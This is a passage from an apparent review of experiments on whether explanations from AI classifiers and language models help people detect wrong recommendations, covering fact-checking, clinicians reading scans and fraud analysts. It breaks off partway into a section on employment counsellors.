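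Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that could have alerted people to the error. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, for example, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

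Readers can check for an inconsistency without outside knowledge, which may explain the difference. However, Kim and colleagues did not vary inconsistency experimentally, so these three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people still agreed with an answer even when its own explanation contradicted it. An operator would get no such warning from an explanation that was wrong but consistent.

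### Evidence and written explanations in fact-checking

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants saw each verdict with a certainty percentage. They could open the two documents the model had based it on within the task, whereas Kim's participants had to leave the page to read a source. The model was right on half the claims.

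One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
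| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. Neither explanation clearly increased or reduced overreliance, even though people found both more helpful than the control sentence. But far fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation, perhaps because it seemed to summarise the evidence well enough.

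Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. The experiment cannot establish this because every group had access. Testing it would require a group that saw the explanations but could not open the documents. Participants who trusted the system less also reported using the evidence more, but this may only be because people who doubt a system check it more.

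Choosing between using a verdict and doing more research also differs from the usual choice to accept or override a recommendation. In an early version, people had to decide whether the claim was true, and several focused on the documents and ignored the model. The researchers changed the question to direct attention back to the model's output, which made the experiment better at measuring reliance. But the early sessions suggest that people with good evidence and enough time may not need the recommendation.

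For a fraud analyst with a long queue, by contrast, a link to an undisputed order from the same address could save a search. An explanation that only restates the address might make her less likely to look for that order.

### Getting people to think first

Another approach, cognitive forcing, changes how people consider the recommendation. It uses interface features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking for an answer before the recommendation appears. Buçinca and co-authors (2021) found that such features reduced overreliance but required more effort from users.

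De Jong and co-authors (2025) applied the idea to the explanation itself. They withheld part of it so that people had to do some of the reasoning themselves, and reported that this reduced overreliance. The designers knew the missing part and left it as an exercise for the user, which can help only if the user is able to work it out. Someone can complete part of a route through a maze, but an analyst who sees three of six SHAP factors has no way to calculate the other three.

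The timing of an explanation may matter too. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had each participant answer 30 science questions with advice from a simulated AI. For each question, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People who had just reported high trust were more likely to switch to a wrong answer from the AI on the next question, while those who had reported low trust were more likely to reject a right one.

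The researchers then changed the display based on these ratings. If trust was below 5, the AI gave a supporting explanation, with reasons for its answer. If trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, with reasons its answer might be wrong. The researchers tested each intervention in three settings, two with lay people and one with doctors. Counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high, and supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejection by 13% to 31% when trust was low.

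Explanations shown on every question were less useful. In one of the two lay settings, constant supporting explanations made people with low trust more likely to reject correct advice. In the other, where the AI's stated confidence was too high, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no intervention.

Srinivasan and Thomason also made people with high trust pause for 10 seconds before their final choice. This reduced overreliance, although it gave them no new information about the AI or the question. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust. The pause result suggests that some of the benefit attributed to explanations could come from having to stop and think. People who received supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the effect could be due to the explanations, the delay or both.

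These interventions would be hard to use at work. Participants learned the right answer after every question, but an analyst may not find out for weeks whether an order was fraudulent, if she finds out at all. The system also relied on people to report their trust after each decision, and attempts to infer trust from behaviour were not accurate enough to replace those reports. Each lay group also had only 30 people.

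### What the pooled studies show

Individual experiments differ in tasks, explanations and participants, so researchers have also combined their results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled the first nine eligible articles. People did better with explained recommendations than with no aid, but no better than with recommendations alone.

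Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles containing 33 studies. He included only classification tasks with objectively correct answers, and excluded forward simulation. He compared XAI-based support with no aid using data from about 4,600 people, and with the recommendation alone using data from about 7,700.

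The studies differ in difficulty, so Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

standardised difference = (average score with explanation − average score without) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups. A result of 0.5 means that people with an explanation scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than people without one. Haag used a version called Hedges' g, which corrects for a tendency to overstate differences in small samples.

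In the used-car experiment, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. The last column of the table uses this figure to convert each pooled result into percentage points of accuracy for a study with the same spread.

| Comparison | Pooled gain | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained recommendation against no aid | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 6.0 points |
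| Explained recommendation against recommendation alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.0 point |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.6 points |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 3.2 points |

An explanation would thus add about one correct decision in every hundred. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person with an explained recommendation would outscore a randomly chosen person with no aid about 64% of the time. They would outscore someone with only the recommendation about 53% of the time, where 50% means no advantage.

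The result for low-risk studies is not statistically significant, since its confidence interval includes zero. Explanations may still have a small average effect, because the interval runs from a small loss to a gain of 0.14, which would be 1.6 points in the used-car experiment. A large average benefit is unlikely.

Haag assessed each study's risk of bias by checking, among other things, whether researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they removed participants afterwards. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. The gain over the recommendation alone was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those raising some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. When Haag left out the four high-risk studies, the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Part of the apparent benefit of explanations may therefore come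 from weaknesses in the studies.

The type of explanation did not account for the differences between results. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences could be due to chance. Much of the variation between studies came from five unusual results. Without them, the results were fairly consistent, with a gain of 0.10.

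These averages measure the share of correct decisions across right and wrong recommendations combined. Even the gain of 0.09 could therefore come entirely from people agreeing more often with classifiers that are usually right. Haag's comparison group also varied, because some people who saw no explanation did see a confidence score.

A broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found similar results across 106 experiments on people working with AI, many of which did not include explanations. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

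### How much an explanation could have helped

A small effect may mean that the explanation was poor, that people used it badly, or that the task left little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, used decision theory to separate these possibilities. They imagined an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of available information relates to the right answer and always makes the best choice. They then estimated four quantities:

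- **R₀** is the ideal decision-maker's score when she knows only how common each answer is. If half of all reviews are fake, she scores 50%.
- **R_X** is her score when she can also examine the case itself.
- **R_A** is her score when she sees only the decisions that people made without an explanation.
- **B₁ − B₀** is the effect that researchers measured, the average score of real people with the explanation minus the average score without it.

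The difference R_X − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. R_X − R_A is the part of that gain that people's own decisions did not already capture. If this second difference is close to zero, even a very good explanation can add little.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the prediction adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, because she could work out anything it implied from information she already had. In the order for two phones, she would already know the device, the address and the score, and exactly how they relate to fraud, so she would learn nothing new from the six coloured factors.

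Real analysts are not ideal, so factors may still help by directing attention or reducing effort. The proof also does not cover explanations that add outside information, such as a link to an earlier order. The sources in Kim's experiment added such information, which may be one reason they reduced agreement with wrong answers while explanations did not.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from two earlier studies. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the classifier, some saw similar reviews, and others saw a random heatmap, which highlighted words regardless of their importance. The second study was Bansal's experiment with book and beer reviews.

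| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 points | +7 to +13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points | +4 to +11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 points | +3 to +10 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 point | −1 to +2 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 points | −3 to +1 |

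Explanations had much more room to help in one task than in the other. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the value that an ideal decision-maker could have extracted from the text. But most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a book or a beer, and the explanations for that task contained almost no useful information that their own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that this analysis would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment.

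The random heatmap makes the success with hotel reviews harder to interpret. Its highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons, yet it produced a gain of 7 points, compared with 10 for the real heatmap. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is not certain that the real heatmap was better. Without the random version, researchers would probably have attributed the whole gain to insight into the classifier.

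The coloured words may have made the advice look better founded, so people accepted it more often. This would have raised their accuracy if the classifier was better than people at detecting fake reviews. The colours might also have made people read more carefully. We can't tell which happened from the accuracy figures, but we could from the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions. If people accepted both more often, the heatmap made the advice more convincing, whereas if they accepted more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, it helped them tell the two apart, even though its contents were meaningless.

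In the same analysis, Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must make answers easier to verify. They argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer, because it may help people make better use of other information. For instance, a warning that the model is unreliable for a certain type of order would not tell an analyst whether this order is fraudulent, but it could prompt her to rely on what she knows about the customer. The random heatmap also improved accuracy without giving people anything to verify, but this result is much weaker evidence that unverifiable explanations help people catch errors, since agreeing with the model more often could have produced the same gain.

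The estimates of potential value are less certain than the measured changes in accuracy. The hotel-review data did not include the original explanations, so Guo and colleagues generated new ones from the published instructions. They also had to group similar texts, because an ideal decision-maker who saw each unique review with its answer could memorise the answers.

They recommend that future studies start with a pilot in which people make decisions without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that provide the information people miss. In fraud review, a company could record which wrong recommendations its analysts accept when they see only the score. If many of these involved orders from returning customers at a new address, a list of past deliveries might help more than another chart of the factors behind the score.

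## Experiments with clinicians and fraud analysts

Doctors and fraud analysts have much more knowledge to check an explanation against than study participants who judge used cars or hotel reviews, so they might recognise a bad reason. If expertise makes partial explanations work, professionals should reject more wrong recommendations with an explanation than without one. Researchers have tested this mostly on clinicians, usually with heatmaps over medical images.

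### Hospital clinicians and biased classifiers

Jabbour and co-authors (2023) ran one of the largest tests, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each clinician saw nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers measured accuracy as the share of assessments that were correct.

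Eight of the nine cases are relevant here. Two had no AI input and served as a baseline, and six came with a classifier's rating for each diagnosis. The classifier was reasonably accurate in three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately trained it to be biased in the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased classifier that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating and the other 231 to see only the rating.

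| Shown with the case | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | | |
| Standard classifier | 75.9% | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard classifier and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased classifier | 61.7% | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased classifier and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

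With a biased classifier, clinicians did much worse than they had on their own. Heatmaps improved their accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they did not come close to making up the loss. With the standard classifier, the group with heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the group without, but the two intervals overlap so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

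The heatmaps for the biased classifiers highlighted plainly irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. But a bright patch over a bone does not show a doctor that the classifier has used the bone to estimate age, or that it treats age as a sign of pneumonia. She has to infer both and then decide to discount the rating, so a faithful explanation of bad reasoning may not look absurd even to an expert, as it should. As Jabbour said, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The students who looked at LIME's explanations of the husky classifier had an easier task because snow is easy to recognise.

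This trial's results count against the assumption behind the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, but they come from written cases. The clinicians could not examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and each had only three cases in which to notice a bias. A doctor who used the pneumonia classifier for months might realise, with or without a heatmap, that it gave the same answer for nearly every old patient.

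### Neurosurgeons reading brain scans

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested a good classifier that made ordinary mistakes, whereas Jabbour's heatmaps came from classifiers trained to be bad. Jin's team asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to read up to 25 brain scans and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the classifier's answer and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 heatmap methods they compared because it reflected the classifier's computation most accurately.

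The doctors averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the classifier's answer and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. The first increase was statistically significant but the second was not. With or without the heatmap, the doctors did no better than the classifier, which was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

Jin and colleagues also report how often the doctors and the classifier agreed at each stage. Their counts make it possible to separate the scans that the classifier got right from those it got wrong:

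| Correct decisions by doctors | Alone | With the classifier's answer | With the heatmap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| When the classifier was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

Seeing the classifier's answer led doctors to correct 36 of their own mistakes and to abandon eight right answers. The heatmap then prompted 13 further changes, nine for the better and four for the worse. On balance, doctors returned to only one of the eight right answers they had abandoned. If heatmaps helped experts recognise a classifier's errors, the improvement should appear in the bottom row of the table.

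The doctors always saw the heatmap last, after answering twice. Some may have been reluctant to change their answers again, and others may have changed theirs only because they looked at the scan a third time. The design could therefore hide a benefit or create a false one, though either effect would have to be small, given 13 changes in 759 decisions.

Before seeing each heatmap, the neurosurgeons said whether they wanted one, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the classifier. They rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, giving an average of 6.1 out of 10, but a close match did not guarantee a correct prediction. In two of the paper's illustrated examples, the heatmap for a correct prediction scored 3.1 and the heatmap for an incorrect one scored 4.1. Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps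 failed because they gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features that could have helped a doctor spot a mistake.

### Why many clinician studies look more positive

Most published studies of clinicians report that explanations help. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies that had appeared by November 2025. This table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly:

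| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, or resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are worse when studies measure outcomes closer to the operator's job. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and their results were mixed. Asking clinicians to rate their own understanding is a poor substitute for testing it. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often believed they had understood an explanation when they had not.

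The 23 positive results for diagnosis are less impressive than they look, because the comparison could be with doctors who had no AI. The review counts the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although about five of those six points came before anyone saw a heatmap. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier trial by Lundberg and co-authors, in which five anaesthetists had to recognise when a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall. The anaesthetists did better with a prediction and a SHAP display, but no group saw the prediction alone.

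*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit and includes the right comparison, but its researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept all advice would therefore get a perfect result.

Study quality is a further problem. In 33 of the 51 studies, ten or fewer people evaluated the explanations, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Two of those eight, one of them the neurosurgeon study, asked doctors to make diagnoses with increasingly detailed support. In the other, Rezaeian and co-authors gave 28 clinicians several levels of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses, from confidence scores up to maps of the tumour's location. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

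### When the classifier is wrong

In the largest experiment the review discusses, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Rezazade Mehrizi and co-authors found that heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their count because the researchers had made the explanations by hand instead of computing them from a classifier. Still, if radiologists do not use hand-made explanations to detect errors, computed ones seem unlikely to help them more.

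One possible reason is that doctors do not look more closely at an explanation when they most need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which intensive-care physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin and the patient's data. An experimenter playing the nurse asked them how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in the next hour. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's recommendations unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, eye-tracking showed that the physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

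*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 31 medical geneticists that separated a classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. For each of 18 photographs of children's faces, the geneticists chose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected", first on their own and again after seeing the classifier's probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw a heatmap and a score for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the classifier was right on 12 and wrong on six.

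| Change after seeing the classifier's output | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classifier right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, classifier wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, classifier right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, classifier wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong predictions misled both groups equally. On a confidence scale from −2 to +2, doctors who saw explanations became more confident than the others when the classifier was right, and lost more confidence when it was wrong. They may have sensed that a prediction was wrong without changing their answer. A clinic could use this drop in confidence by sending low-confidence cases to a second doctor, but Sümer and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference, and 13 people are too few to rely on.

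Radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also interpret them, seem no better protected. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 qualified and student radiographers X-rays of arms and hands, with a classifier that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The participants saw a heatmap first and the classifier's diagnosis afterwards. This feedback made them more accurate, except when the classifier was wrong. It also did not make the students more accurate on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study, which was reasonable given its record. Nobody saw the diagnosis without the heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the heatmap added anything.

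### Explanations that offer a comparison

Both positive safety results in the review came from studies by Cabitza and co-authors that used displays other than ordinary heatmaps. In one study, 16 doctors saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction, and both their accuracy and their sense of when to trust the system improved. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays make doctors weigh alternatives, whereas a heatmap only requires them to look. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations worked when they gave people something to check. A past case with a known diagnosis is evidence about medicine as well as about the classifier.

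Explanations that use medical concepts have had some success too. For fetal ultrasound, Bashir and co-authors showed 46 clinicians in six hospitals which anatomical landmarks the system had identified and how good the image was. The clinicians found this useful in about three quarters of cases. That doesn't show that the explanations helped them catch errors, but a doctor can check the scan to see whether the system has found the right landmark. In prostate imaging, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly because they marked the wrong places, while seven radiologists in another study scored tumours more accurately with concept-based explanations.

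These studies are small, and the statistically strongest support for this group of methods comes from people who are not clinicians. Mertes and co-authors randomly assigned 118 people to see either heatmaps or counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to change for the classifier to reverse its answer. The counterfactual images led to better understanding and more trust than the heatmaps did. Ud Din and colleagues call this study the most rigorous in their review of clinicians, but they also note that its participants were not medical experts.

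Very few researchers have tested explanations on real patients. When Carlile and co-authors gave 45 emergency physicians a pneumonia classifier with heatmaps early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, according to the review. A more recent trial in three centres reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries with a classifier that included explanations, so the effect of such systems varies with the task and setting.

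Much less is known about how clinicians respond to rationale text. The review covers only images, not written reasons. Sümer and colleagues cite research in which language models outperformed physicians but did not improve the physicians' own decisions. A capable adviser therefore may not make its user more capable, but this research concerns the models as a whole and does not isolate the effect of their written reasons. The closest evidence on rationale text comes from lay people. Written explanations made them more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

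### Explanations that doctors have corrected

Explanations can become more useful to experts when experts help improve them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a system that recommends insulin doses. The researchers began with a method related to SHAP that also gives credit to pairs of features. Three specialists reviewed its explanations, and the researchers turned the specialists' objections into mathematical constraints on later explanations.

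Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart: once with no help, once with the recommended dose, and once with the recommended dose and its explanation. The researchers measured error as the average distance from the dose a panel of specialists had chosen.

| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
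| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Dose and explanation together were significantly better than no AI, mainly because they helped the four less experienced clinicians. The improvement from the explanation alone, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not significant, but it may still be real because the sample was only eight clinicians.

He and his colleagues also tested explanations with shuffled contents on ten cases. The benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians, so the clinicians were evidently reading the explanations and not just feeling reassured by them. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may reflect doubt rather than worse doses. A nonsensical explanation that makes a doctor doubt a good recommendation affects her decision without helping her judge the recommendation.

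The corrections changed the explanation but not the dosing model, so they could hide the model's errors. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar after lunch had gone up. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which the specialists considered medically wrong. The constrained version showed it raising the dose. This was an improvement if the explanation method had made the mistake, but if the model itself had responded in the wrong direction, the correction hid a fault that a doctor could otherwise have noticed. Agreement with specialists rose from 58.6% to 80.6% on one measure, but it can't distinguish between these two cases because it measures plausibility.

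### Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts

Doctors see heatmaps more often than ranked factors. The best evidence on ranked factors comes from two experiments at one online merchant. Both used real past payments, the merchant's own classifier and the same three professional analysts.

In the first, Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts 200 payments with the order data only and 200 with the classifier's score as well. They then showed the score with its six largest factors, as identified by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a simpler method for decision-tree models. Each method covered 300 payments. The analysts could approve or decline each payment, and they were right 62.0% of the time with the data only, 51.0% with the score and between 56.5% and 59.7% with the factors. The score seemed to harm the analysts' judgement, and the explanations seemed to undo most of the harm.

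For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the set-up to match the analysts' real work:

- The first experiment had used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. The second kept the actual rate of about 15%.
- The analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of the share of correct decisions.
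- Two placebo displays joined the real ones. One showed factors picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address.

Lost revenue takes account of the fact that the merchant's two kinds of mistake differ in cost. If an analyst declines a legitimate order, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future orders are worth three times this one. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the order. Approving a fraudulent order costs about three times its value, once the merchant has counted the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these figures,

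share of revenue lost = (0.8 × D + 3 × F) / (4 × L),

where *D* is the value of the legitimate orders declined, *F* the value of the frauds approved and *L* the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 stands for a legitimate order plus the customer's future purchases. For a $1,000 order, a wrong refusal costs $800 and a wrong approval costs $3,000.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Frauds caught, second | Revenue lost, second | Seconds per decision, second |
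|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP factors | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter factors | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME factors | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and random factors | | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant factors | | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

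None of the real explanations significantly changed revenue lost, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. But analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, losing around half the time the score had saved them.

The LIME results show why the choice of measure matters. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, because they declined fewer good orders and let more costly fraud through. Accuracy is not very informative when 15% of payments are fraudulent. Someone who approved every payment would catch no fraud but would still be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition.

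### Factors with no meaning

The placebo displays separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all. If the real factors helped analysts judge a payment, the analysts should have done better with SHAP than with random factors or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds of a timestamp. They lost 9.7% of revenue with SHAP, 9.0% with random factors and 9.7% with irrelevant ones.

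The analysts were less confident with the placebo displays than with the real ones, and rated the available information much lower, even though they could still see the order data and the score. With the real explanations, they said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone, but their decisions did not improve to match.

The first experiment also provides evidence that the contents of the explanations mattered little. Analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods, even though the methods often picked different factors. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their top six factors, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the classifier's 111 features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of its explanations, so it could hardly help an analyst tell one order from another.

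In the insulin study, by contrast, shuffled explanations made a difference. The explanations listed up to ten items that a clinician could compare with what she knew about dosing, and a reversed effect would have looked plainly wrong. A fraud analyst who sees a random factor, such as the age of an account, may find nothing strange in it.

### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their findings as drastically different from those of the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, and attribute the change to their more realistic design. This account is only partly right, because they say the earlier study found a statistically significant gain from explanations, while Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. With 200 payments in one group and 300 in the other, chance alone could produce a gap as large as SHAP's gain of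 nearly nine points.

The artificial fraud rate does explain one earlier conclusion, that analysts decided best without help from the classifier. The analysts approved most payments, so they made many more mistakes when half of the payments were fraudulent than they would have with fewer frauds. If they had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of good orders in a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been most accurate with explanations (between 78% and 80%), followed by the order data alone (about 77%) and the score (about 72%).

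In that recalculation, though, explanations still beat the score alone, so the fraud rate cannot have removed their advantage. The advantage disappeared when the analysts judged new and larger samples, where they did about as well with the score as with any explanation. Most likely, the analysts' poor result with the score in the first experiment was partly bad luck, which made explanations look good by comparison. The revenue measure also showed that even a real gain in accuracy might be worth nothing to the merchant. In the second experiment, the score itself raised accuracy by almost six points but had no appreciable effect on revenue, because the analysts caught no more fraud than before.

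### Limits of the fraud experiments

Both experiments had only three analysts, who were all the merchant had available for this work. The researchers could not assign people to separate groups, so every analyst worked through the conditions in the same order: the data, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebo displays. Analysts may have been slower with SHAP because factor displays were new to them, and they may have learned to ignore the display before they reached the random factors. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge this. The order matters less for revenue, which hardly changed from start to finish, but practice could have hidden a small harm or benefit.

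Each condition also included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and about 39% with the real explanations. This difference could be chance, but it would matter to a merchant if it were real. The study gives good reason to doubt that factor displays help much, but it does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The classifier also did not recommend a decision on these mid-range scores, so the analysts had no clear advice to accept or override. The experiment tested whether factors helped them judge uncertain cases, which is close to their actual job, and not whether factors helped them notice when a confident classification was wrong. The analysts received no feedback on their decisions, and told the researchers that this differed from their ordinary work, where they learn from results.

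In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for two changes. They wanted the screen to use the explanations to make the relevant information more prominent, so that they could work faster. They also wanted to see how the highlighted factors had corresponded to past decisions. For the two phones, the screen might show how often orders from a new device to an unfamiliar address had turned out to be fraudulent, which is evidence that the six coloured factors leave out.

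## Field evidence from employment services, child welfare and military targeting

The fraud analysts judged past payments, so their mistakes cost the merchant nothing. Field studies follow people whose decisions take effect and who may also consult other records and answer to a supervisor. Few such studies compare operators who see an explanation with operators who see only a score. The strongest was done at a public employment service in the European Union.

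### Counsellors and long-term unemployment

When someone registers as unemployed with this service, a counsellor must assess the risk that the person will stay out of work for a year or more. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier they built to help. It used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and gave each person a probability and a rating of low, medium or high risk. The counsellor could keep the rating or replace it with her own, and recorded her confidence from 1 to 5.

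Six job centres took part between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers randomly chose three where the 79 counsellors saw six SHAP factors along with the probability and the rating. The 77 counsellors at the other three did not see the factors. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed so they could check the final ratings.

For a high risk rating, the factor display listed the six factors that had raised the risk most, so a counsellor couldn't see what had counted in the candidate's favour. For a low rating, it listed the six that had lowered the risk most. Only a medium rating came with three of each.

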